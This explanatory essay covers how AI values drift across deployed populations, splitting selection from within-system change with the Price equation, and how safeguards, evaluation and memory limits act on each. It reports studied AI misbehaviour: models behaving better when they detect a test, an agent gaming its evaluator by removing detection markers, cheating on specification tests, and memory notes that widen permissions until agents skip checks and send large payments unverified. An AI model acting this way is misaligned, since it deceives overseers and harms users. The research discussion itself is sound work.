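# Population-level and individual-level safeguards against shifting AI values

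## Two ways the values of deployed AI systems can shift

An AI system's values, in the behavioural sense, are the stable tendencies in what it does, such as how often it flatters or deceives the people it talks to, or breaks a rule. This definition leaves open whether the system has inner experience. Many AI systems are in use at once, and their average tendency can drift over the years without anyone intending it.

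The population is all the AI systems in use in a given domain, each weighted by its usage share. A system's usage share is the fraction of all conversations, tasks or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that it handles. A value shift is a change over time in the weighted average of these systems' values.

The average values of the AI systems people use can shift because people switch between systems, even if no system changes. This is called selection, after the equivalent process in biology. The average can also shift through within-system change, which happens when a developer trains a system further, someone rewrites its standing instructions, or it stores text from earlier conversations and rereads it later. An observer who sees only the average cannot tell the two apart, but they need different remedies. For example, a ban on updates does not stop customers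 from moving to a more flattering assistant.

The economists Lo and Zhao (2026) model the same distinction mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Their populations consist of lineages. For AI systems, a lineage is an AI model together with the models that developers train, fine-tune or distil from it. In what they call Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps the behaviour it inherited, and only the lineages' shares of the population change. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Selection can only spread a tendency that some system already has, so Darwinian adaptation in the model can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. With learning, the time needed no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start.

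### Lewontin's conditions among AI models

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another, different types must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) quotes the first two conditions directly from Lewontin. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, argues that AI development is likely to meet all three.

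Variation is the easiest to see. Developers build for different markets, and their models come out with different habits.

Models can inherit tendencies in several ways, the simplest of which is copying. A provider that wins customers runs more copies of the same model. The copies start out with identical tendencies because they share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and change only when someone trains it further. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little more on a narrower set of examples, or distil it, which means training a new model on its output. Both methods preserve the original's tendencies less faithfully than copying does. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares training on model output to biological inheritance, and merging two models' weights to sexual recombination. According to the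 paper, a rare capability can vanish when each model learns from a single parent, and merging parents with complementary abilities can restore it.

A deployed model has differential success when its share of usage grows. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes this in terms of computing power, defining a model's offspring as the running instances that its resources carry into the next cycle of training and deployment, with each cycle lasting between three months and a year. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that this kind of success favours "selfish" systems, but whether it does depends on what competition rewards.

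*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) disputes that these conditions hold, arguing that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI. Many models are monolithic and do not generate variants of themselves, and even a group of models becomes more alike when all optimise the same objective on the same data. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI models will keep producing new adaptations over generations. It has less force against value shift over a year or two, which requires only that the systems in use today differ and that some gain a larger share of use. Inheritance is almost trivial in that case, because the models' weights persist. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) recounts that George Price, whose equation comes next, held that selection applies to collections of inanimate objects as well as to organisms that reproduce.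 If models do converge, selection weakens because there are fewer differences for it to act on.

Researchers also disagree about how close AI has come to evolving outside human control. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about "evolvable AI" against the charge that they overstate how near a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find Müller et al.'s distinction between human-controlled "breeder" settings and open "ecosystem" settings useful, but think regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. Values can shift even when humans do the selecting, because the average across deployed systems changes as firms and customers move from one assistant to another.

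### The Price equation

Price published in 1970 an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from everything else. For usage shares it reads:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz]

The symbol z stands for the measured tendency of one system, such as the percentage of its answers that flatter, and Δz for the change in that measure between two dates. The symbol w stands for the system's success, measured as its usage share at the later date divided by its share at the earlier one, so w = 1.4 means that its share grew by 40%. E[ ] is the average over all systems, weighted by their earlier shares. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when systems with high z tended to gain share, negative when they tended to lose it, and zero when gains in share had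 no association with z. The mean of w is 1 because shares add up to 100%. Biologists must include the mean of w as an extra factor because the populations they study grow and shrink.

Frank (2012) gives the full three-line derivation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Here, q and q′ are a system's earlier and later shares, z and z′ are its earlier and later rates, and Σ is a sum over all systems.

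1. The change in the mean is Σq′z′ − Σqz.
2. Subtracting Σq′z and adding it back gives Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z).
3. Since q′ = qw, the sum with q′ − q equals Cov(w, z), and the sum with z′ − z equals E[w Δz].

Cov(w, z) therefore measures how much the change in shares would have shifted the average z if every system had kept its old behaviour. E[w Δz] measures how much the changes in behaviour shifted that average, with each system weighted by its new share of use.

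Critics, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, have called the equation a tautology. Frank had used the word himself, in the sense of a formal equivalence, and values the equation because it separates selection from other sources of change. The equation describes exactly a change that has already happened, but it cannot forecast on its own because it contains no information about next year's w or Δz. It also does not distinguish among the causes grouped in E[w Δz], which includes everything the selection term leaves out. For example, a system that nobody has modified may flatter more simply because its users have begun to ask different questions.

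### Two assistants over one year

Suppose two assistants, A and B, each have half of all use. A flatters in 10% of its answers and B in 30%, so the mean is 20%. A year later, B has drawn users away from A, and both flatter more often than before.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share at the start (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Share a year later (q′) | 30% | 70% |
| Success (w = q′/q) | 0.6 | 1.4 |
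| Flattery at the start (z) | 10% | 30% |
| Flattery a year later (z′) | 14% | 32% |
| Change in flattery (Δz) | +4 points | +2 points |

The new mean is 0.30 × 14% + 0.70 × 32% = 26.6%, a rise of 6.6 points.

The selection term is Cov(w, z), the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. The average of w times z is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.4 × 30% = 24%. The average of w is 1 and the average of z is 20%, so Cov(w, z) is 24% − 1 × 20%, or 4.0 points. The within-system term, E[w Δz], is 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 2 = 2.6 points. The two terms add up to 6.6 points.

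The covariance measures only an association, so the 4.0 points do not show that users like flattery. B may have attracted users with a lower price or faster answers, and those users got its flattery too.

The changes in behaviour are weighted by the new shares. At the old shares they would come to 3.0 points (half of 4 plus half of 2), and the sum would be 0.4 too high. *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) explains the gap with the rule for the difference of a product. When both factors change, the rule includes an extra term equal to the product of the two changes. Here that term is −0.4 points because A, whose flattery grew most, lost share. The Price equation includes it in within-system change by using the final shares, on the reasoning that a later behaviour belongs with the later population.

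### What counts as one system

To apply the equation, an analyst needs an earlier population, a later population, the tendency of each member in both, and a rule that traces every later member back to an earlier one. For AI systems, the rule is the difficult part. Frank notes that the mathematics permits any assignment of descendants to ancestors, even an arbitrary one. His earlier article, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), makes the same point about grouping. The theory works for essentially any groups, though most possible groups have no biological meaning, and selection among the members of a group appears as change within the group.

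If new training caused the increases in flattery in both assistants, the same observations are consistent with at least four ways of dividing the 6.6 points.

| What counts as one system | Selection (points) | Within-system change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together, as one company's family of models | 0 | 6.6 |
| Each product name | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Each product name, but B's update counts as a new model | 5.4 | 1.2 |
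| Each version of the weights | 6.6 | 0 |

In the lower two rows, w is undefined for the new model because its share starts at zero. The sum Σ(q′ − q)z can still be computed, using the new model's flattery at launch as its z.

Product names are a poor guide to how the values of deployed AI systems shift. An update under an old name, such as OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update of GPT-4o, looks like a change in a system that people already have. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of that update, which describes a model that validated users' doubts and reinforced negative emotions. A provider can also release the same weights under a new name. Sales figures would then show one product replacing another, and a regulator who counted names would record that a flattering model was gone, even though the values in use had not changed.

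Copies raise a different problem, because it is unclear how to count them. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. The answer matters a great deal for liability, which is their concern, but mostly doesn't matter for value shift, because usage share measures the work done and not the number of agents doing it. Lo and Zhao avoid the problem in a similar way by defining an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, so that a large model counts as many individuals and population size tracks compute. When several companies' models do a job together, dividing the credit still requires a rule, and tokens are probably the simplest unit.

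Memory and instructions are harder to leave out when deciding what counts as one system, because copies of the same weights may come to behave differently if their stored conversations or instructions differ. For example, one model might serve as a bank's help desk and, under warmer instructions, as a companion app. If use shifts from the help desk to the companion app, average flattery will probably rise. An analyst who defines a system by its weights would see one system becoming more flattering, while an analyst who also counts instructions would see two unchanged systems and a shift in use between them. If memory counts too, a product that keeps a separate memory for each customer gives every customer a slightly different system.

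Philosophers have not settled what counts as an individual AI system either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six framings of an AI "self" from recent work: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the system with its surroundings. It also describes a view on which changing the model mid-conversation ends one virtual instance and begins another. *The Artificial Self* holds that human concepts such as identity and agent often fit AI systems badly. A safeguard can work without resolving these questions as long as it uses a fixed convention. The most useful starting point is to define an individual system as one set of weights together with the instructions, tools and memory it runs with.

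It is still unclear when a changed system counts as the same system. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replaces one by one. Legal tests have their own criteria for when a model counts as changed. For choosing safeguards, a sensible rule is to look at how people come to use the new model. If the old version's users receive new weights without choosing them, the system counts as the same one and the effect belongs in E[w Δz]. If users, firms or a regulator have to choose the new model, it counts as a new system and its gains count as selection. This rule ignores model names and assigns each change to the term where someone can act on it. It is still a convention, and two audits that use different conventions will report different splits for the same year.

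### Seven safeguards and the terms they act on

Population-level safeguards affect which systems spread, and so act on Cov(w, z). There are four main kinds. Deployment licensing allows a system into use only after it has met set conditions, which keeps the share of any system that fails them at zero. Withdrawal ends access to a model already in use, which reduces its w to zero. Companies call the notice of withdrawal deprecation and the end of access retirement. Diversity requirements spread use across several unrelated models, which limits how far any one model's w can move the population towards monoculture, where most use depends on one model or its close relatives. Market rules, such as those on default settings or how easily customers can switch, change what wins share and so change the association between w and z.

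An individual-level safeguard constrains how a system can change, which affects E[w Δz]. Weight freezing keeps a deployed model's weights fixed, which removes the part of Δz that comes from new training. Update review tests a proposed change before release and blocks it if its Δz would be too large or in the wrong direction. Memory limits restrict what a system can store and reread, which reduces the part of Δz that builds up during use.

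Neither kind of safeguard can replace the other. If A and B had not changed but users had moved as they did, mean flattery would still have risen from 20% to 24%. If both assistants had changed as they did but each had kept half the users, it would have risen to 23%. Some ordinary business decisions involve both kinds of safeguard. For example, a provider that retires a model and automatically moves its users to the successor has carried out a withdrawal, but by the rule above those users have received an update, and any difference in the successor's behavior enters the average through E[w Δz].

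## Measuring which process is at work, and how fast

An analyst who knows each system's rate and usage share on two dates can use the Price equation to split the value shift into its two terms with simple arithmetic, but those data are hard to get.

A workable procedure goes as follows.

1. Fix the population, the tendency and the rule for what counts as one system. The population might be the assistants that people in one country use for health questions, and the tendency the percentage of answers that agree with a false belief the user has stated.
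2. Put the same questions to every system at regular intervals, say every three months. Question both the live products and pinned snapshots, which are model versions whose weights the provider promises not to change.
3. Obtain each system's usage share for the same dates.
4. Compute the selection term from the changes in share and the old rates, and the within-system term from the changes in rate and the new shares.
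5. State the error of each term and the smallest change that the test could have detected.

The snapshots serve as a control. If a live product flatters more than it did in spring and its snapshot behaves as before, the product has probably changed. If both have changed by the same amount, the cause is more likely the test or the software that runs the models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of the model's bias halved between June and August under a fixed model identifier, while a related component did not change. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers do not control the software and settings that the provider puts around the weights.

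### What outsiders can measure in 2026

Anyone with an account can question most deployed systems, but it is often unclear which system is answering. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model providers on what they disclose after release. All nine offer dated or numbered model identifiers, and five document an identifier that customers can pin. Many customers instead use an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two providers publish which snapshot each alias currently stands for, and none of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

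The same scorecard found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety report. This looks like the providers' choice, since one hosting company, Replicate, already labels each deployment with a fingerprint computed from its contents. Contracts are another obstacle, because six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

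Testing through the API, the interface that programmers use, is cheap but can mislead about how the product behaves. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusion. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the chat window. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (such as flattery and reinforcing delusions) through the API as in the chat window. GPT-5 showed more in the chat window, by a smaller margin, so an analyst can't correct API results with a fixed factor. When they retested one API alias two months later, the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed.

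Much cheaper monitoring can show when to rerun such tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes requesting a single token every hour and recording the model's probabilities for the candidate tokens. This costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) at GPT-4.1 prices. Over more than four months, the method detected 37 likely changes across 189 endpoints. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the changes, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method detects a change but doesn't show whether the model now flatters more.

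Usage shares are harder to get than answers. Kirgis and colleagues note that there is little public information on how people use chatbots at scale, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that outsiders can't verify. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, who said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Calculating a usage share would also require knowing how much each person used ChatGPT and how much people used its competitors.

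| Data needed | What outsiders can get | What only the provider holds |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a fixed model | Answers from pinned snapshots, where the terms allow testing | Proof that the served model is the evaluated one |
| Behaviour of the live product | Answers collected in the chat window, often by hand | The snapshot, instructions, filters and routing behind each answer |
| Usage shares | Company announcements, and download counts for open models | Conversations, tasks and tokens for each system, by kind of use |
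| Behaviour with real users | Conversations that users choose to publish | Full logs |

An outsider without data on usage shares can still work out how much selection could matter. If two assistants differ by 20 percentage points in how often they flatter, the average changes by 1 point for every 5 points of usage share that move from one to the other. If they differ by only 2 points, even a large movement of users barely changes the average, and the analyst can concentrate on updates.

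### Stating the error

Language models answer differently each time, and the AI models that usually grade the answers make mistakes. In an example from *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. The paper takes this as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change, which is possible, but a single repeat can't rule out ordinary randomness.

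*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures noise with a null test, in which the same model answers the same questions twice. The true difference is zero, so any gap between the two samples is noise. With 30 questions, each in six phrasings, the gap was typically about 3 points.

He uses the noise to calculate the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. This was roughly 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better judge would barely help, because the judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability.

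In the earlier example, assistant A's flattery rose by 4 points and B's by 2. Suppose a 30-question test can detect a drift of at least 6.5 points in each assistant, and the errors are independent. With later shares of 30% and 70%, the smallest detectable within-system term is then about 5 points. The true value was 2.6, so the test would probably miss it. About 120 questions would lower the limit to 2.5 points. The selection term depends more on the shares. If B's later share was really 65% instead of 70%, the selection term falls from 4 points to 3.

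As Kaplan points out, a judge's bias cancels in a before-and-after comparison if the bias stays the same. In the selection term, however, it cancels only if the judge is equally wrong about every system. A judge that is lenient towards the style of one company's models will distort the measured effect of users moving to that company.

Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect whether a test detects drift. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, then tested whether it would decline offers of more resources or access than its task needed. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it declined about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it declined 30 points less often. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore bring out a change that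 earlier tests missed. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, and in small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial updates. The result is still a good reason to test with reasoning both on and off.

### An average that does not move

A steady average is weak evidence that nothing is changing. Suppose users move between the two assistants as before, but each assistant now improves by 4 points.

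| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 50% | 50% | |
| Share a year later | 30% | 70% | |
| Flattery at the start | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Flattery a year later | 6% | 26% | 20% |

Selection raises the mean by 4 points and within-system change lowers it by 4, so it stays at 20%. Users are moving steadily towards the more flattering assistant, and the updates are just enough to offset that shift. A regulator could miss this by tracking only the mean, which would look stable, or by testing only the systems, which would show two successful updates.

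The balance may not last. If the developers stop improving their assistants and B's share reaches 85% the following year, the mean rises to 23% even though neither system has got worse. Freezing both systems at that point would preserve the improvements already made, but it would also prevent further improvements, which are the only thing offsetting selection.

The same thing can happen inside a single system. If an update introduces flattery in 5% of answers and removes it from another 5%, the flattery rate stays the same even though one answer in ten has changed. This may matter a great deal if the new flattery reaches people in a mental health crisis. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model deployments, proposes counting how often two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome for the same request, such as when one answers and the other declines. That count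 would miss the flattery, because both versions answer. To catch it, an analyst has to label each answer as flattering or not and compare the labels request by request. Combining several tendencies into one score can also hide changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven dimensions did not move even though two of them shifted clearly, so it is best to compute the two terms separately for each tendency.

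### Errors in the tests and the weights

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In each closed model family, the newest model scored highest.

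Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they thought they were not. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

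Measurements of a value shift can be distorted if a model's ability to detect tests changes over time. A model that always behaves 5 points better in tests than in ordinary use will still show the right trend. But if an updated model detects tests that its predecessor missed, and behaves better in them, measured flattery falls while customers receive as much of it as before. The analyst then reports a within-system improvement that occurred only in the tests. Outsiders can reduce this risk by writing questions that resemble ordinary use. Providers can also grade samples of real conversations, which reduces it further.

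The test may change too. Its designers add questions, and the AI judge may be called through an alias that now points to a newer model. Storing every answer lets the analyst correct for a new judge by regrading last year's answers with it. Choosing the questions is harder, because a fixed set may end up in the training data and a new set breaks the comparison with earlier years. *RADE* recommends running both a fixed set and a fresh one on every update, which seems right. A system that improves only on the fixed set has probably learned those particular questions.

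Usage shares can mislead even when they are accurate, because they count each conversation or user equally. Suppose one system breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks and another in 5%. If the second system's share of conversations grows from 5% to 6%, selection raises the average violation rate across conversations by 0.04 percentage points. But if firms have also raised its share of payment approvals from 20% to 60%, the average across approvals rises by 1.6 points. No single weighting is correct for every purpose, so a sensible audit reports the average both by conversation and by a measure of consequence suited to the domain, such as money moved or patients advised.

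### Inheritance among models on Hugging Face

Outsiders can trace model lineages on a large scale only for open models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Many entries name the model the developer started from, which let the researchers build family trees.

One study treated each model's metadata, such as its listed licence, languages and task, as its DNA. It measured inheritance by comparing the terms in two models' metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. The likely explanation is that developers who fine-tune a model tend to change the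 same things in the same direction.

The mutation rate for a trait is one minus the overlap between parent and child models, averaged over all parent-child pairs. If a parent lists languages A, B and C and its child lists B, C and D, they share two of the four languages listed between them, so the rate for that pair is one half. Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 inheritances, mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the terms of the original. Language support narrowed, usually towards English alone. Children's model cards, the documents that describe a model, were about half as long as their parents', and the wording of the cards for about 30% of derivative models suggests automatic generation.

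None of these traits is a value in the sense of how a model behaves. A developer can change the licence or shorten the model card without changing the weights. The behaviour of Kaplan's fine-tuned models shifted by tens of points, but the harmful and harmless versions could easily have the same metadata. Laufer and colleagues also caution that they could trace only the relationships that developers had recorded, and that changes to the website affect what developers report.

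The study doesn't separate selection from within-system change either, because its drift figures are based on parent-child pairs that aren't weighted by use. The dataset includes download counts, and anyone can run open models, so a researcher could test how a whole family of models behaves and weight the results by downloads. However, a single download may go unused or serve a million customers.

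### Adaptation speeds in Lo and Zhao's model

So far, the clearest answers about how quickly each process can work are theoretical. In the November 2026 model introduced earlier, Lo and Zhao compare selection alone with two faster mechanisms. All the numbers below come from that model under chosen parameters, not from measurements of AI systems.

In each generation of the model, the environment is in one of two states, and the first occurs with probability p. Every individual chooses between two actions, taking the first with probability f. The first action succeeds only in the first state and the second only in the second. Individuals who choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, because a lineage that always takes the same action dies out as soon as the other state occurs. Growth regret is the expected logarithmic growth that a lineage loses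 in each generation by behaving differently:

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao simulate a jump in p from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that is best at 0.6. The rest still behave as if p were 0.4, which gives them a regret of 0.081, or about 8% less growth per generation. Lo and Zhao then count the generations until the whole population's regret falls to 1% of its initial value.

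| Mechanism | How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only the lineages' shares change | about 145 |
| Lamarckian | The poorly adapted lineage also closes 10% of its remaining gap each generation and passes this on | about 22 |
| Agent-directed | It also tries one random variant of itself each generation, which closes up to half the gap | about 6 |

Selection is slow here because the best behaviour starts out rare. With a growth advantage of 0.081, a lineage that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 114 generations to reach half the population, and it barely affects the average until late in that period. If it started at half, the whole adaptation would take about 40 generations.

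The same arithmetic applies to products. Assistant B's share of all use rose from 50% to 70% in a year. At that pace, a newcomer with one user in 10,000 would need about eleven years to reach half the market, while an assistant that already had 10% would need less than three. Selection can therefore shift values quickly when it acts among popular assistants, although a rare tendency takes a long time to spread.

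The ranking of the mechanisms depends on the parameters. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone, because slow learning still reduces the differences that selection acts on. A generation is one round of reproduction, which Lo and Zhao equate with one cycle of improving a model or agent. They give no calendar length for it in this paper, but if it lasted three months to a year, as in their paper on human-AI coevolution, 145 generations would take 36 to 145 years and six would take one and a half to six years. An agent that rewrites its own code might complete a cycle much faster.

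"Adaptation" in this model means moving towards whatever the environment rewards. If customers reward flattery, falling regret means more flattery.

Lo and Zhao also prove a theorem about systems that improve themselves against a wrong target. If the evaluator that picks the best variants gives its highest score to a behaviour other than the true optimum, the lineage approaches that behaviour exactly as fast as it would have approached the optimum, and its score keeps rising. Its regret measured against the true optimum never falls to zero, and trying more variants brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. As a practical example, they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system of agents that modify their own code. One of its agents earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool calls.

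In the model, the population can still recover if some lineage has kept the right behaviour, because selection depends on real outcomes, not on the evaluator's judgement. But recovery is slowest when the error is small. With a true optimum of 0.6 and a target of 0.5, the correct lineage's advantage is only about 0.02 per generation, and it would take more than 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Markets may not provide even this correction, because what customers reward can be the wrong target.

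The theorem is also a reason to hide an audit's questions from developers. If they train their models against the auditor's test, measured flattery will fall quickly whether or not customers receive less of it.

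## Freezing weights and limiting memory

Freezing a language model's weights prevents new training from changing it. Its answers can still change, because they also depend on its context. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including the user's messages, its standing instructions and any notes from earlier sessions.

| Part of the system | What changes it | Does a weight freeze stop the change? |
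|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training | Yes |
| Context of the current session | Each new message, file or tool result | No |
| Stored memory | Notes that the system writes, or saved conversations | No |
| Standing instructions | The operator, or in some designs the system itself | No |
| Tools | The operator, or a system that writes or downloads its own | No |

This gap matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a payment service. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes updates that don't change the weights as a popular design, especially for agents that run on another company's model through an API. The operators of these agents often can't retrain the model, so the agent rewrites its own notes, instructions or tools after a task. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps its memory in plain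 text files that it reads and edits.

There is good evidence that deployed agents learn through text, but it is less clear how much they learn. None of the studies below measures what share of use has memory switched on, so they can't show how much memory contributes to value shift across a population.

### Five ways to limit memory

| Limit | What carries over | What can still change behaviour |
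|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing, so every request starts from the same instructions | Text within the request, including files and web pages |
| Session only | The conversation, until the session ends | Everything that has happened so far in a long session |
| Expiry | Entries younger than a set age | Recent entries, and old ones if each use renews them |
| Reviewed writes | Entries that a person or program has approved | Approved entries that the agent applies too widely |
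| Reset | A saved copy that the operator has tested | Whatever builds up before the next reset |

Resets work best together with a weight freeze. If the weights haven't changed, restoring the old memory, instructions and tools returns the agent to the state the operator tested. Otherwise, the operator also needs a saved copy of the old weights.

### Weights and memory tested separately

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent that improves itself through experience drifts into harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They separately tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows), so their results are useful for choosing between safeguards.

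In the main memory experiment, the weights never changed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of real software bugs and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment tested one agent on one model, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding a lot of text about coding.

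In another experiment, seven models received a short history of past actions and customer ratings, across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. The models never acted unsafely without the history, but with it they acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. One medical agent, whose history linked reassurance with high ratings, suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound.

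Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, one agent stayed stable until round 60 and then became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The researchers used only ten test questions at each checkpoint, so the exact timing is uncertain. Still, an operator who resets memory every month could easily miss a change that needs only one conversation.

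Every model that updated its weights by training on data it had generated became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the models tracked over 200 training steps. A weight freeze would have prevented this. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. In the coding agent, by contrast, deleting the strategies should restore the original refusal rate, because nothing else had changed.

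An automatic optimiser rearranged a coding agent's steps to improve its results on ordinary programming problems, a change that neither a weight freeze nor a memory limit would have prevented. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them. After this seemingly harmless change, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

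### How harmless notes lead to unsafe actions

Even a one-line note can have a large effect. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the scripted user told it to stop asking. The model finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session and gave the same model a simulated high-stakes task that called for asking the user or running a check before acting.

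Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped this step in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81% and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. In one simulated case, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. All the notes came from coding chores, but they had about the same effect on everyday tasks.

The researchers describe two ways this happens. In the first, the agent's note records broader permission than the user gave. For example, "Go ahead, no need to check with me", said during a clean-up, becomes a rule never to ask for confirmation. Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average on a five-level scale. In the second, the agent applies an accurate record too broadly. When the researchers loaded the raw transcript, which showed the original context,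 instead of a note, the two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of episodes.

This is a serious problem for reviewed writes. A note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it caused, so a reviewer can't pick out the dangerous notes by reading them. A filter for malicious content wouldn't help either, because the notes contain nothing malicious. A reviewer could do better by loading each proposed note into a copy of the agent and running high-stakes tests before approving it, though this takes far more work than reading a sentence.

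Notes also changed how often the models flattered users. After users asked for kindness about a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. These effects could cancel out in an average across many users while making each person's assistant less reliable.

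Some models were less affected than others. In a test that could be passed only by violating the specification, notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely changed Fable 5's.

These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues chose tasks outside the scope of the notes and loaded the memory every time. When handling a payment, a product that retrieves only the most relevant entries might not load a note about deleting files.

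### Separating memory from a changing workload

An agent's mistakes can increase over a year because its memory has grown or because its work has become harder. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* how easily an analyst can confuse the two. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron, covering the months before its collapse. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

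One way to test whether memory causes violations is to save copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of interactions, then ask the agent the same questions with each copy, without letting it store anything new. An otherwise identical agent with no memory answers the same questions. A violation counts as caused by memory only if the agent with memory fails, the one without memory does not, and the harmful content can be traced to something in memory. An auditor can use the same method to measure how much of a system's Δz comes from memory.

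Across eight memory designs, violations due to memory rose as harmless history accumulated. Shuffling the history made little difference, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. The effects were largest on questions that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. A random sample of questions showed the same trend, but at lower rates.

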